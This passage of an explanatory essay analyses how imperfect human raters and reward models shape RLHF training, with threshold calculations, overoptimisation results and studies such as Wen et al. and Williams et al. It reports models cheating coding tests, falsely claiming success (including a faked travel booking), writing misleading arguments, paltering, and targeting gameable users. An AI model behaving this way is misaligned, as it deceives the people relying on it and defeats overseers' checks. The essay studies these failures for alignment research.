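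The personal stakes differ as well. Reviewers know that their reports may determine whether a journal publishes a paper. A GlobalLogic rater told Bansal that she and her colleagues didn't know where their work went or what it was for. People may be more careful when they know what their work is for and can be held responsible for it.

Journals have tested something close to this by telling reviewers that authors, other reviewers or the public will learn their names. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled these trials and found that named reviewers wrote slightly better reviews, by 0.14 standard deviations, but were less likely to recommend rejection. If half of anonymous reviewers would reject a manuscript, the pooled estimate implies that about 36% of named reviewers would, although the trials varied a good deal. Godlee's reviewers found no more of the planted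 errors when they had to sign their reports. Personal accountability seems to make reviewers a little more thorough and considerably more lenient, so it could increase wrong approvals.

Raters rarely face whoever wrote an answer they reject, so accountability might not make them lenient in the same way. They may still face a supervisor, a consensus meeting or a client who decides whether to pay. Jackson-Artis once had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer. She imagined somebody sitting in their car after the diagnosis, searching for the text she was editing. She cared a great deal about getting it right, but she still knew little about the subject.

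## What optimisation does to a detection rate in theory

Even careful raters will miss some errors. Training makes these errors more common if a model scores better by making them, and rarer if it scores worse. A small calculation shows how often raters must catch an error so that making it doesn't raise the model's average score.

### When an error pays

Suppose a chatbot in training sometimes makes a particular kind of error when it summarises drug trials. If raters miss the error, the summary scores $g$ points more than a correct one would have, perhaps because it reads more smoothly. If they catch it, the summary scores $c$ points less. Raters catch it with probability $d$, so on average the error changes the score by

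$$(1-d)\,g - d\,c$$

Training discourages the error when this is negative, which happens when

$$d > \frac{g}{g+c}$$

If a missed error gains 1 point and a caught one loses 4, the threshold detection rate is 20%. Training would make such errors rarer even if raters missed nearly four out of five of them.

This works because training changes habits. Suppose the policy makes the same kind of error in 1,000 summaries and raters catch 300. The 700 missed errors gain 700 points and the 300 caught ones lose 1,200, so the habit loses 500 points overall. Training then makes the error less frequent, even in summaries like the 700 where nobody noticed it. Journals don't get this benefit, because a reviewer who catches an error in one paper does nothing about the same error in others.

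The calculation assumes that all 1,000 errors come from one habit. Perhaps raters usually notice missing patients when the trial's abstract mentions them, but almost never when the number appears only in a table. A policy that can distinguish these cases may learn to mention the patients in the first and omit them in the second. The two kinds of error then have different detection rates, and one rate may be above the threshold while the other is below it.

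The threshold also depends on how much a missed error gains. If it gains nothing, any chance of being caught is enough to discourage it. If it gains as much as a caught error loses, raters have to catch more than half of the errors. Hard tasks probably raise the threshold, because an honest attempt may score badly and a convincing wrong answer then gains more by comparison. With a gain of 16 points and a loss of 4, the threshold is 80%.

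Bowkis and colleagues cite figures that fit this pattern. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Training presumably gives little reward for honestly reporting failure, though these figures don't show that training caused the behaviour.

A policy can also get below the threshold by changing how it presents an error. In Hosking's experiment, crowdworkers marked 57% as many factual errors as the researchers did when answers were cautious, and 9% as many when answers were assertive. If we treat these ratios as rough detection rates and the threshold is 20%, training would discourage false statements in a cautious tone and encourage them in an assertive one. Assertive answers also got higher overall scores, so the policy may gain more from a missed error in an assertive answer.

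### Three errors and one average

Suppose the chatbot's summaries contain three kinds of error, each in 10% of outputs. Some summaries misquote the trial's main result, some claim a benefit for patients the trial didn't study, and some leave out the eleven patients who dropped out. The gain is still 1 point and the penalty is still 4.

| Error | Detection rate | Average effect on score |
|---|---|---|
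| Misquoted main result | 60% | −2.00 |
| Benefit claimed for the wrong patients | 30% | −0.50 |
| Omitted dropouts | 5% | +0.75 |

The average detection rate is about 32%, close to the 29% that Schroter's reviewers achieved on their first paper. Enough training eliminates the first two errors but rewards the third.

If the omission stays at 10% of outputs, perhaps because few trials give the policy an opportunity to make it, total errors fall by two thirds, from 30 per hundred outputs to 10. The raters' average detection rate before training would have understated this effect. They missed about two thirds of errors, so someone who knew only that average might have expected most errors to remain.

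If the omission spreads to 50% of outputs, total errors rise from 30 to 50 per hundred outputs, and the number that raters miss rises from 20.5 to 47.5. In this case, the average detection rate overstated how well the raters could supervise the model.

Raters catch only 5% of the remaining errors in both cases. The detection rate can therefore fall while the model gets much better. As Bowkis and colleagues predicted, the errors left after optimisation are the ones reviewers tend to miss, but there could be many or few of them.

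The measured average also depends on which errors the experimenters choose. If they plant six misquoted results, three exaggerated benefits and one omission, the same raters will score about 46%, but training on their judgements would have the same result as before. A developer would learn more from a separate rate for each kind of error, since Schroter's reviewers caught biased randomisation about twice as often as the other errors.

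### Mistakes that cancel and mistakes that don't

If 25 people judge a question independently and each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Training can tolerate random error for the same reason.

If all 25 are wrong on the same 30% of questions, pooling their judgements doesn't improve accuracy, and it can even reduce it. On a question that misleads most people, so that each has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of 25 will be right about 15% of the time.

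A majority vote judges finished answers, but in training the answers change in response to the judgements. Rad and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when an unreliable checker supplies the reward. They consider a training method called GRPO, in which the policy writes a group of answers to each question and training favours those that score above the group's average. If $p$ is the share of wrong answers, it changes at the rate

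$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\,\frac{\eta J\,[p(1-p)]^2}{s}$$

Here $J$ is the share of right answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the overall speed, and $s$ is the spread of rewards within a group. Everything in the formula except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether accuracy rises or falls. If the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, wrong answers eventually disappear. If it accepts wrong answers more often, they come to dominate. If it accepts both equally often, accuracy drifts without improving.

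Suppose a judge catches 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. It then accepts 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, so $J$ is 0.2. When half the answers are wrong, the formula gives training a quarter of the speed it would have with a perfect judge. On this theory, training still heads towards no wrong answers at all, so the 30% detection rate makes it slower without making the final model worse.

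That is the most favourable reading of a low detection rate. It assumes that the judge is equally likely to accept every wrong answer, and it also depends on the false-alarm rate, which the BMJ trials didn't report. $J$ is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. The journal reviewers in Chauvin's study criticised 19% of inadequate items and 20% of adequate ones, so their $J$ was about −0.01. For the reporting of harms, they criticised 10% of inadequate reports and 25% of adequate ones, giving −0.15. A policy trained to avoid that criticism would learn to report harms less adequately. The novices using the COBPeer checklist had a $J$ of +0.47 overall.

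False alarms also raise the threshold for the three errors in the trial summaries. If raters wrongly penalise a share $f$ of correct summaries, an accurate summary is no longer safe from the penalty, and the threshold becomes

$$d > \frac{g + fc}{g + c}$$

With the same gain and penalty, a false-alarm rate of 10% raises the threshold from 20% to 28%. A false-alarm rate of 20% raises it to 36%, so claiming a benefit for the wrong patients, which raters catch 30% of the time, now yields a net gain on average. When a missed error brings no gain, the threshold equals the false-alarm rate, $f$, which is Rad's condition.

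*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the theory on models learning to write code, using sets of tests that accepted too many wrong programs but still separated right from wrong on average. The theory predicts that wrongly accepted programs should die out under these conditions. Their share didn't grow in any of the three families of runs, but it fell in only one. In the other two it stayed level, even when training ran twice as long.

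Close to half of the reward that leaked through the tests went to programs with real bugs. These programs were concentrated on certain tasks that could be identified in advance. This resembles the case where the omission stays at 10%. The average was a correct guide to whether errors would spread, but it couldn't show where they were still being rewarded.

### Limits on drift from the starting model

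To penalise drift, developers usually measure it by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy $\pi$ and the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

For each output $y$, the logarithm compares its probability after training with its probability before, and the sum averages this over the trained policy's outputs. Keeping only outputs of a kind that the starting model produced 10% of the time gives a sum of 2.3 nats, and keeping only outputs of a kind it produced 0.1% of the time gives 6.9 nats.

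With the penalty, the policy that scores best is the one that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[U] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $U$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. This policy multiplies the starting probability of each output by $e^{U/\beta}$ and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. For an error that changes the score by $a$ points, the odds of making it are multiplied by $e^{a/\beta}$.

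The table applies this to the trial summaries, assuming that the three errors occur independently and their effects on the score add up. The first three columns after the penalty show how many errors of each kind appear per hundred outputs.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Misquoted result | Wrong patients | Omitted dropouts | All errors | Share caught | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 32% | −0.18 |
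| 2 | 3.9 | 8.0 | 13.9 | 25.8 | 21% | −0.01 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 6.3 | 19.0 | 26.8 | 14% | 0.08 |
| 0.34 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 50.2 | 52.7 | 6% | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 82.5 | 83.4 | 5% | 0.61 |

With a strong penalty, training slightly reduces the number of errors. As the penalty weakens, the errors that raters can see keep declining, but the omission spreads faster than they decline. The score rises with each row of the table, so developers who relied on it would choose the weakest penalty and get the worst summaries. This is overoptimisation, and it can happen without any change in the raters or the kinds of error available.

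Counting the errors that raters report would also be misleading. Raters report 9.5 errors per hundred outputs from the starting model and 3.3 when the penalty is 0.34, although the true number rises from 30 to 53.

A strong penalty restrains improvements as well as harmful changes. At a strength of 2, it holds the omission to 14% but leaves most of the exaggerated benefits in place. This is because the penalty depends on how unusual an output was for the starting model, regardless of whether the output is better or worse.

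It protects best against errors that the starting model rarely makes. At a strength of 0.34, the odds of the omission are multiplied by about nine, which raises its rate from 10% of outputs to 50%. If the starting model had left out dropouts in only one in 10,000 summaries, the same factor would have raised the rate to about one in 1,100. But this omission may be common from the start. In Chauvin's sample, 39 of the 119 submitted manuscripts gave inadequate information about what happened to their patients, and a model trained on papers like these would presumably have learned to do the same.

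For the same reason, a reward model that is accurate on average can still lead to bad results. Suppose it scores 999 out of every 1,000 of the starting model's outputs correctly and greatly overrates the other one. A test on the starting model's outputs would find it 99.9% accurate. If training then shifts the policy entirely to the overrated kind of output, a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the starting model, the reward model will be wrong every time. It needs to be accurate on the outputs that the policy ends up producing, and nobody can sample those before training.

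OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reported that training for tasks such as summarisation could typically move a model about 10 nats from its starting point before true quality began to fall. Choosing the best-scoring of about 60,000 answers would move it equally far. In principle, 10 nats is enough to turn something the starting model did once in 22,000 outputs into something it always does. Quality held up that long, which suggests that much of the drift went into real improvements, but the number of nats doesn't measure how much.

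### Extreme errors and ordinary ones

A drift penalty can fail more severely when a few outputs are overrated by enormous amounts. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the error in the score, and shows that the outcome depends on how likely extreme values of $X$ are.

An error distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare only slowly. Suppose the starting model has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing something that the reward model overrates by 100,000 points. A policy that writes it once in a thousand outputs has drifted by only about 0.01 nats, but its average score has risen by 100. The other 999 outputs are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are heavy-tailed, there are always policies with arbitrarily high reward, almost no drift and no gain in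 quality.

The result is much better if errors are independent of quality and light-tailed, meaning that extreme values quickly become rare. Relaxing the penalty then raises true quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound. Similarly, if luck has only a modest effect on marks, the students with the highest marks will mostly be both lucky and able. But if a clerical error occasionally adds a million marks, the top students will be the ones with clerical errors, and their ability will be average.

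Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores were mostly roughly normally distributed, and so light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for strings that one of the models would overrate. Using the best string in 1% of outputs would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03 points, so it was a very poor exploit. This is reassuring about those two models, though both are small and old by current standards.

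The condition requires errors to be independent of quality as well as light-tailed, and independence is harder to satisfy. A summary that leaves out the dropouts scores well because it omits something the reader needs to know, so the error in the score is larger when the summary is worse. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that errors in practice probably aren't independent of quality. They also conclude that the drift penalty can't be the only reason RLHF has worked as well as it has.

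Neither result covers the trial summaries. No summary can gain more than a point from the omission, and capping the reward this way prevents the catastrophic failure, in which a policy gets an enormous score from one very unusual output. But the omission can still spread to most outputs, because it starts out common and usually raises the score.

Some developers adjust the penalty during training to keep drift near a target. Kwa and colleagues doubt that this helps much when errors are heavy-tailed. They imagine a policy that can vary the quality of its responses, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme each exploit is. If drift is held fixed, the policy can make its exploits more extreme only by exploiting less often or lowering quality. Once the reward is large, lowering quality reduces it less than exploiting less often would, so training will push towards lower quality.

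### The 2022 forum debate

A debate about alignment research raised the question of whether selecting work that looks right also selects work that is right. In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Leike proposed building an AI system that could help produce better alignment techniques, instead of trying to solve the whole problem first. Leike argued that people can solve only a small part of all possible problems, and that fully solving alignment may not be one of the problems they can solve. Carlsmith later borrowed the term "alignment MVP" for AI that can safely automate alignment research at or above the level of top human experts.

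In a forum discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that training a system to produce strategies that look promising to a reviewer also trains it to fool the reviewer. Paul Christiano, one of the developers of RLHF, thought this depended on the field. He said that recognising a good answer is far easier than finding one in mathematics, that some other fields depend entirely on complicated judgements, and that alignment is somewhere in between. Wentworth replied that evaluation is easy only in fields that have found robust definitions of what they study, and that alignment has not yet found such definitions.

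Another commenter supposed that, of all texts 10,000 bits long, $2^{200}$ are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and $2^{100}$ of these are correct. A promising proposal picked at random then has a one in $2^{100}$ chance of being correct. A system needs another 100 bits of selection for truth to find a correct one, and the commenter argued that selecting further for appearance can't provide them.

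Someone asked whether all those persuasive proposals would still look good after Christiano had studied them for a week, or only in a short evaluation. The reply was that more scrutiny would reduce their number, perhaps from $2^{300}$ in a training loop to $2^{200}$ after a month of Christiano's time and $2^{150}$ after five years. By these illustrative guesses, persuasive proposals would still outnumber correct ones by about a quadrillion to one after five years.

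The argument assumes that reviewers' mistakes are entirely systematic, since a proposal either belongs to the persuasive set or doesn't. If mistakes are partly random, repeated review helps. When a judge always approves good proposals and approves bad ones 70% of the time, each judgement supplies about half a bit of selection for truth, so roughly 200 independent judgements would supply the missing 100 bits. But if every reviewer overlooks a flaw, adding reviewers supplies no selection against it. The counting argument therefore works well for omissions that raters almost never catch, but poorly for errors they catch 30% or 60% of the time.

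Wentworth made a similar argument about ten-page documents. The space of possible documents is large, and each complicated constraint rules out all but a tiny fraction of it. Being good is a further complicated constraint on top of looking good, so few documents that look good are also good. Christiano objected that this applies just as well to people. If it were right, almost everything a person wrote that looked like good alignment work would be persuasive but bad, a conclusion Christiano called "kind of true and kind of not true". Christiano suggested thinking instead about delegating the work to sociopathic humans, who could do it well but would have no particular wish to.

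Wentworth answered that people can inspect their own thinking, so someone who writes a proposal can judge it by how they arrived at it as well as by how it looks. Explaining the reasoning clearly can give others some of that assurance, because a whole train of thought is harder for a person to fake than a conclusion. An AI system may think so differently from people that faking a human-sounding explanation would be easier for it than actually reasoning that way.

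Another commenter gave a simpler reply to the objection about human work. People's proposals may contain honest mistakes, but nobody is likely to have selected them for looking secure while being insecure. Such selection is also the main difference between training and a planted-error trial. In the counting argument, every persuasive text is equally likely. Human authors produce a small and unusual subset of these texts, because most of them are trying to be right. A model that imitates them starts out producing roughly the same kinds of text, and training on approval can then change what it produces.

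One participant concluded that the problem arises only if developers use reinforcement learning on human evaluations. A model that imitated existing alignment research would be no more misleading than the research itself, and might still speed up the work a great deal. In terms of the drift penalty, this is a policy that stays at the starting model. It avoids the risks of training but also loses the benefits, so it would keep making errors that raters could easily have removed.

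Christiano thought the time available for evaluation mattered a great deal. In a short evaluation, fooling people is obviously easier than doing good work. In a long one, with equally well-informed critics pointing out holes, he expected good work to become easier quite quickly. He summed up Wentworth's position as the claim that evaluation is no easier than generation until people are almost perfect at it, and Wentworth agreed that this was where they differed. Christiano thought the claim was obviously wrong, because how well people can evaluate arguments about alignment determines whether delegating the work is easier than doing it themselves.

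The threshold model is closer to Christiano's view. Raters don't have to be nearly perfect, because catching an error 30% of the time can be enough to remove it. But an improvement helps little if the detection rate stays below the threshold. If the detection rate for the omission rose from 5% to 15%, the omission would still gain 0.25 points on average, and with a weak enough penalty it would still spread. At 25%, training would make it less common.

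Learning to spot a new kind of error can take a long time. Christiano said it is easier to recognise a good encryption system than to design one. One commenter gave the example of AES, a widely used encryption standard, and guessed that designing it took perhaps a tenth of the effort that went into learning which attacks a good system must resist. Until somebody discovers a type of attack, reviewers have almost no chance of noticing that a design is vulnerable to it, and more hours checking for known attacks won't help.

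Leike separated two claims in the discussion. The stronger one is that people can avoid accepting any bad alignment proposal without help. Leike thought this unlikely, but if it were true, RLHF should in principle be enough to train a system that does useful alignment research. He was fairly optimistic about the weaker claim, that people assisted by AI can evaluate proposals better than they can produce them.

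Leike added that wrongly accepting a bad proposal matters much more than wrongly rejecting a good one, because developers can make up for rejections by generating more proposals. Rad's formula partly supports this. A judge who approves only 10% of good proposals and 0.1% of bad ones has a $J$ of about 0.1, so training would be slow but go in the right direction. If good and bad proposals were equally common, about 99% of the approved ones would be good. But the 0.1% rate would have to hold for each kind of bad proposal. If the judge approved one kind 20% of the time, twice as often as good proposals, training would favour that kind however rare it was at the start.

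## Experiments that train a model against its judge

Checking these calculations against real training is expensive because someone has to keep measuring true quality as the policy changes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided most of this cost in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by replacing the human raters with a model.

### A judge that is right by definition

Gao and colleagues took a large reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the true quality of a response. They used this "gold" model to score pairs of responses and labelled the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models to predict these labels, just as ordinary reward models are trained to predict people's preferences. Finally, they optimised responses to score well with a smaller model and used the gold model to check whether the responses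 had really improved.

The gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell with more optimisation, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. The curves fitted two simple formulas, one for reinforcement learning and one for best-of-$n$ sampling, which means writing $n$ responses and keeping the one with the highest score. In both formulas, $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model.

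$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Under the first formula, the gold score returns to its starting value at twice the distance of its peak, which is four times the KL divergence. If quality peaks when the model picks the best of 20 responses, a divergence of about 2 nats, then picking the best of 8,000, at about 8 nats, would give a response no better than one chosen at random. With reinforcement learning, the score returns to its starting value later, at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results at 60,000.

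Larger reward models allowed more improvement before quality fell. More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same ones four times made no difference. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit formula for the effect of data.

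A larger policy gained less from training than a smaller one, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence. The drift penalty had the same effect as stopping early, and it did not raise the gold score at any given divergence. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

The gold model couldn't be wrong, so the smaller models learned from error-free labels, but the quality of the policy's responses still fell. Those labels covered ordinary responses, and optimisation led the policy to write responses unlike them. The same problem would arise with human raters who caught every error.

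Collecting new comparisons of the new responses should help. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into $k$ rounds, with new labels for each, raises the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$ under some simplifying assumptions. But new labels can't correct the judge's own mistakes. The experiment doesn't include such mistakes, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work, since people may choose responses that only appear to be what they want. If the gold model had not penalized leaving out the eleven missing patients, the experiment would have counted the omission as good writing.

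Some newer methods train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model, but they don't avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality and found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods.

### Raters before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) returned to human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They asked people to check answers a model gave before and after RLHF, and compared how many wrong answers people accepted in each case.

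One task was reading comprehension, in which the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other was programming, in which the model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. Wen and colleagues knew which outputs were right because people without a time limit had determined the correct reading answers and each programming problem came with about 34 tests.

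The team trained two models on the reading task, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about similar questions, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. For programming, there weren't enough human ratings to train a reward model, so the team studied how raters checked programs. Raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward matched an individual rater's verdicts almost as well as two raters matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

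Thirty-five people hired through Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then judged the reading answers. They could consult the passage and had three minutes per answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew which model had produced an output.

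Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but raters approved of their outputs more often. The table covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Its detection rates count raters who said they were unsure as having detected the error, because Wen and colleagues counted only confidence above 50% as approval.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong approvals before | Wrong approvals after | Detection rate before | Detection rate after |
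|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar questions | 41.0% | 65.1% | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The increases reported in the paper's abstract, 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, are in percentage points. In relative terms, raters approved about 60% more of the wrong outputs in both cases. In the first reading experiment, their overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

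This is the most direct test of whether a detection rate measured before training holds afterwards, and the rate didn't hold. In the second row, it fell from 53.3% to 29.8%, which happens to be about the rate Schroter's reviewers achieved on a manuscript that didn't change.

The raters used the full three minutes to read answers from either model, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the other model's, so they hadn't become careless. Most of them, between 71% and 90% depending on the experiment, made more errors on the trained model's outputs, which means the increase didn't come from a few gullible people.

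Training had changed the outputs in ways that suited how the raters checked them. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. The trained model's faulty programs were more tangled and contained fewer of the errors that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one case, the original model's program passed 58% of the problem's tests, while the trained model's passed only 27%. Raters could easily find the mistake in the original model's program, but the trained model's program passed every test they wrote.

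Wen and colleagues also tried an automatic detector that uses a model's internal activity. It identified bad programs almost perfectly when they came from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on programs from Wen's RLHF model. Planted-error trials have the same limitation, because success at finding deliberate errors may not carry over to errors that arise in other ways.

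### What the reward model couldn't see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll originally wanted to build on Wen's experiment. When they reran the reading task, they noticed that a trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, so they went through the code.

Chandna and colleagues found that the reward model never saw the story. It received only the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, so it could judge whether an argument sounded convincing but not whether it was true. The policy saw only the first few hundred words of each story. They had GPT-4o check whether these shortened stories contained enough information to answer the question, and in about 88% of cases they didn't. The policy therefore usually had to guess, and could then raise its score only by arguing well for its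 guess.

In the threshold model's terms, this judge had almost no chance of catching a wrong answer except by its style. Training therefore most likely produced only better-sounding arguments.

The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to read.

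Chandna and colleagues then repaired the reading experiment that used the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, which required a newer model that could take longer inputs. They also had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose to about 70% during training, whereas in Wen's experiment it had stayed at about 50%. The reward rose along with accuracy, and the effect they were looking for disappeared.

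In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but again withheld the story from the reward model and shortened it for the policy. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, as expected, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. Either the newer model or the new prompts had therefore been enough to remove that pattern. This makes Wen's result look fragile, and it means Chandna and colleagues go too far when they blame the original pattern entirely on the missing text.

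The researchers didn't repeat the human study, so they showed only that the gap between reward and accuracy disappeared. It is still unknown whether people would find the repaired model's remaining errors harder to catch. They also didn't retrain with the other reward model for the reading task or rerun the programming experiment in full. Their computing budget was tight, and each run took about three days on eight high-end chips.

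The repaired model could be both more accurate and harder to check. Suppose training cuts wrong answers from 50 per hundred to 30, while the share of wrong answers that raters approve rises from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in Wen's experiment. Raters would approve about 23 wrong answers per hundred before training and 21 afterwards. Users would be better off overall, but they would have more reason to doubt any particular answer that a rater had checked and they couldn't check themselves.

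### The reply, and what survives

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate, because they wanted to see what happens to human judgement when supervision is poor. They said they had never prompted the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. They also said that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that they withheld the story to imitate a judge who has no time to check a long text.

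The last point has some merit. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words. At 250 words a minute, Wen's human raters could read about a fifth of one in three minutes. Google's contractors were in a similar position when they had to rate answers about astrophysics without knowing the subject, so people do supply training data on questions they can't check.

But Wen and colleagues presented their experiment as a standard RLHF pipeline, and a developer who found that the reward model wasn't given the passage would normally fix that. A table in the paper's appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but the paper doesn't discuss the omission or mention how severely the code shortened the stories.

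The finding that people became around 20 percentage points worse at catching errors still stands. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training can create an incentive to mislead, but they think the reported effects are inflated. The reading result is good evidence about training with a judge who can't check the facts, but it doesn't reliably show how much detection falls when the judge can.

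The programming result is more reliable because most of the problem descriptions were complete. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect. But the result still depends on ten raters and on a reward that used only two of the available tests.

Wen and colleagues had also trained models with a perfect reward, based on the correct answers for reading and on all the tests for programming. Accuracy rose, and wrong approvals increased much less than with the flawed rewards. So RLHF's training algorithm doesn't by itself teach a model to fool people. The judge's weakness seems to have caused most of the increase in wrong approvals, which agrees with what Chandna and colleagues found when they gave the judge the story.

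### Correct solutions that people can't follow

Even a perfect reward can make outputs harder to check, though. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained an OpenAI model on school mathematics and rewarded it only for the right final answer. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, began to include several approaches to each problem, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct became slower and less accurate as training went on.

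Clarity declined because this training didn't reward it, even though nothing in the training rewarded fooling anyone. By contrast, a perfect reward did little harm in Wen's comparison, perhaps because the tasks were different and the raters had more time.

Kirchner's team then tried to train for clarity. They built a much smaller model, the verifier, to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The larger model earned a high reward in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convinced it. At the start of each round, the team trained a verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones. The new verifier could learn from the errors that had fooled earlier verifiers, which human raters in ordinary RLHF rarely get a chance to do.

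Over the rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, they judged these solutions as well as they had judged the starting model's, although the model now solved many more problems. It solved fewer than the model trained only for correct answers, so training for clarity reduced accuracy. Verifiers also became harder to fool. With a verifier a hundredth of the larger model's size, the team's attacks stopped working after the first round, at least within the amount of training they tried.

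With the sneaky solutions, by contrast, contractors' judgments became less accurate as the rounds went on, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this measurement comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Early sneaky solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while in a later one, the model translated a sentence of the problem into the wrong equation.

In these experiments, the share of errors that people could catch in 45 seconds depended heavily on what the developers had rewarded. Training for clarity is an encouraging option, but it needs a supply of problems with known answers. Kirchner's team had plenty because they chose school mathematics. They left open how to train for clarity without known answers, which developers lack for most alignment research.

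### Rewards from users

Developers can also train on the ratings that users give for free while they chat. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models to simulate the users. Carroll also worked on the re-examination of Wen's experiment.

In one scenario, a user asks a chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to rate the chatbot poorly when it mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded.

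Another scenario involved users who wanted support for harmful habits, such as drug use. Williams and colleagues made only some of these users "gameable", meaning they would reward the chatbot for encouraging the habit. Even when just 2% were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

The feedback in this scenario looked excellent when averaged over all users. If the other 98% always punish harmful encouragement, the average detection rate is 98%, but the rate is zero for the users whom the chatbot learned to pick out.

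Williams and colleagues tried to remove the bad behaviour by having an AI grader discard harmful conversations before training. In the booking scenario, this stopped the chatbot from lying, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking if they were sure about going to New York in that weather. Mixing in standard safety data, up to three quarters of the total, didn't help much either. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

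These results depend on how the researchers wrote their simulated users. They decided that some users would reward bad advice, so the experiment can't measure how many real people do. It does show how efficiently training can find such people if they exist.

Paid raters should be harder to exploit. Williams and colleagues point out that a policy usually has no information about the person who will rate its output, so it can only use tricks that work on average across the whole pool. It gains little from a weakness peculiar to one rater, but it can still exploit weaknesses that raters share.

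Some of these tricks don't involve a false statement. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. Afterwards, more than 80% of its responses received the top rating, an increase of 48%. On one of the study's benchmarks, the responses also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. For example, a summary that accurately reports a drug's benefits but leaves out the patients who quit the trial would be paltering, and a rater who checked every sentence would find no errors.

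### When persuasion is the aim

In Wen's experiment, persuasion was a side effect. Other researchers have tried to maximise it, and their results give some idea of how much a policy could gain by learning to persuade.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a reward model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least twelve possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With open models, this moved people's opinions 2.32 points further on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points.

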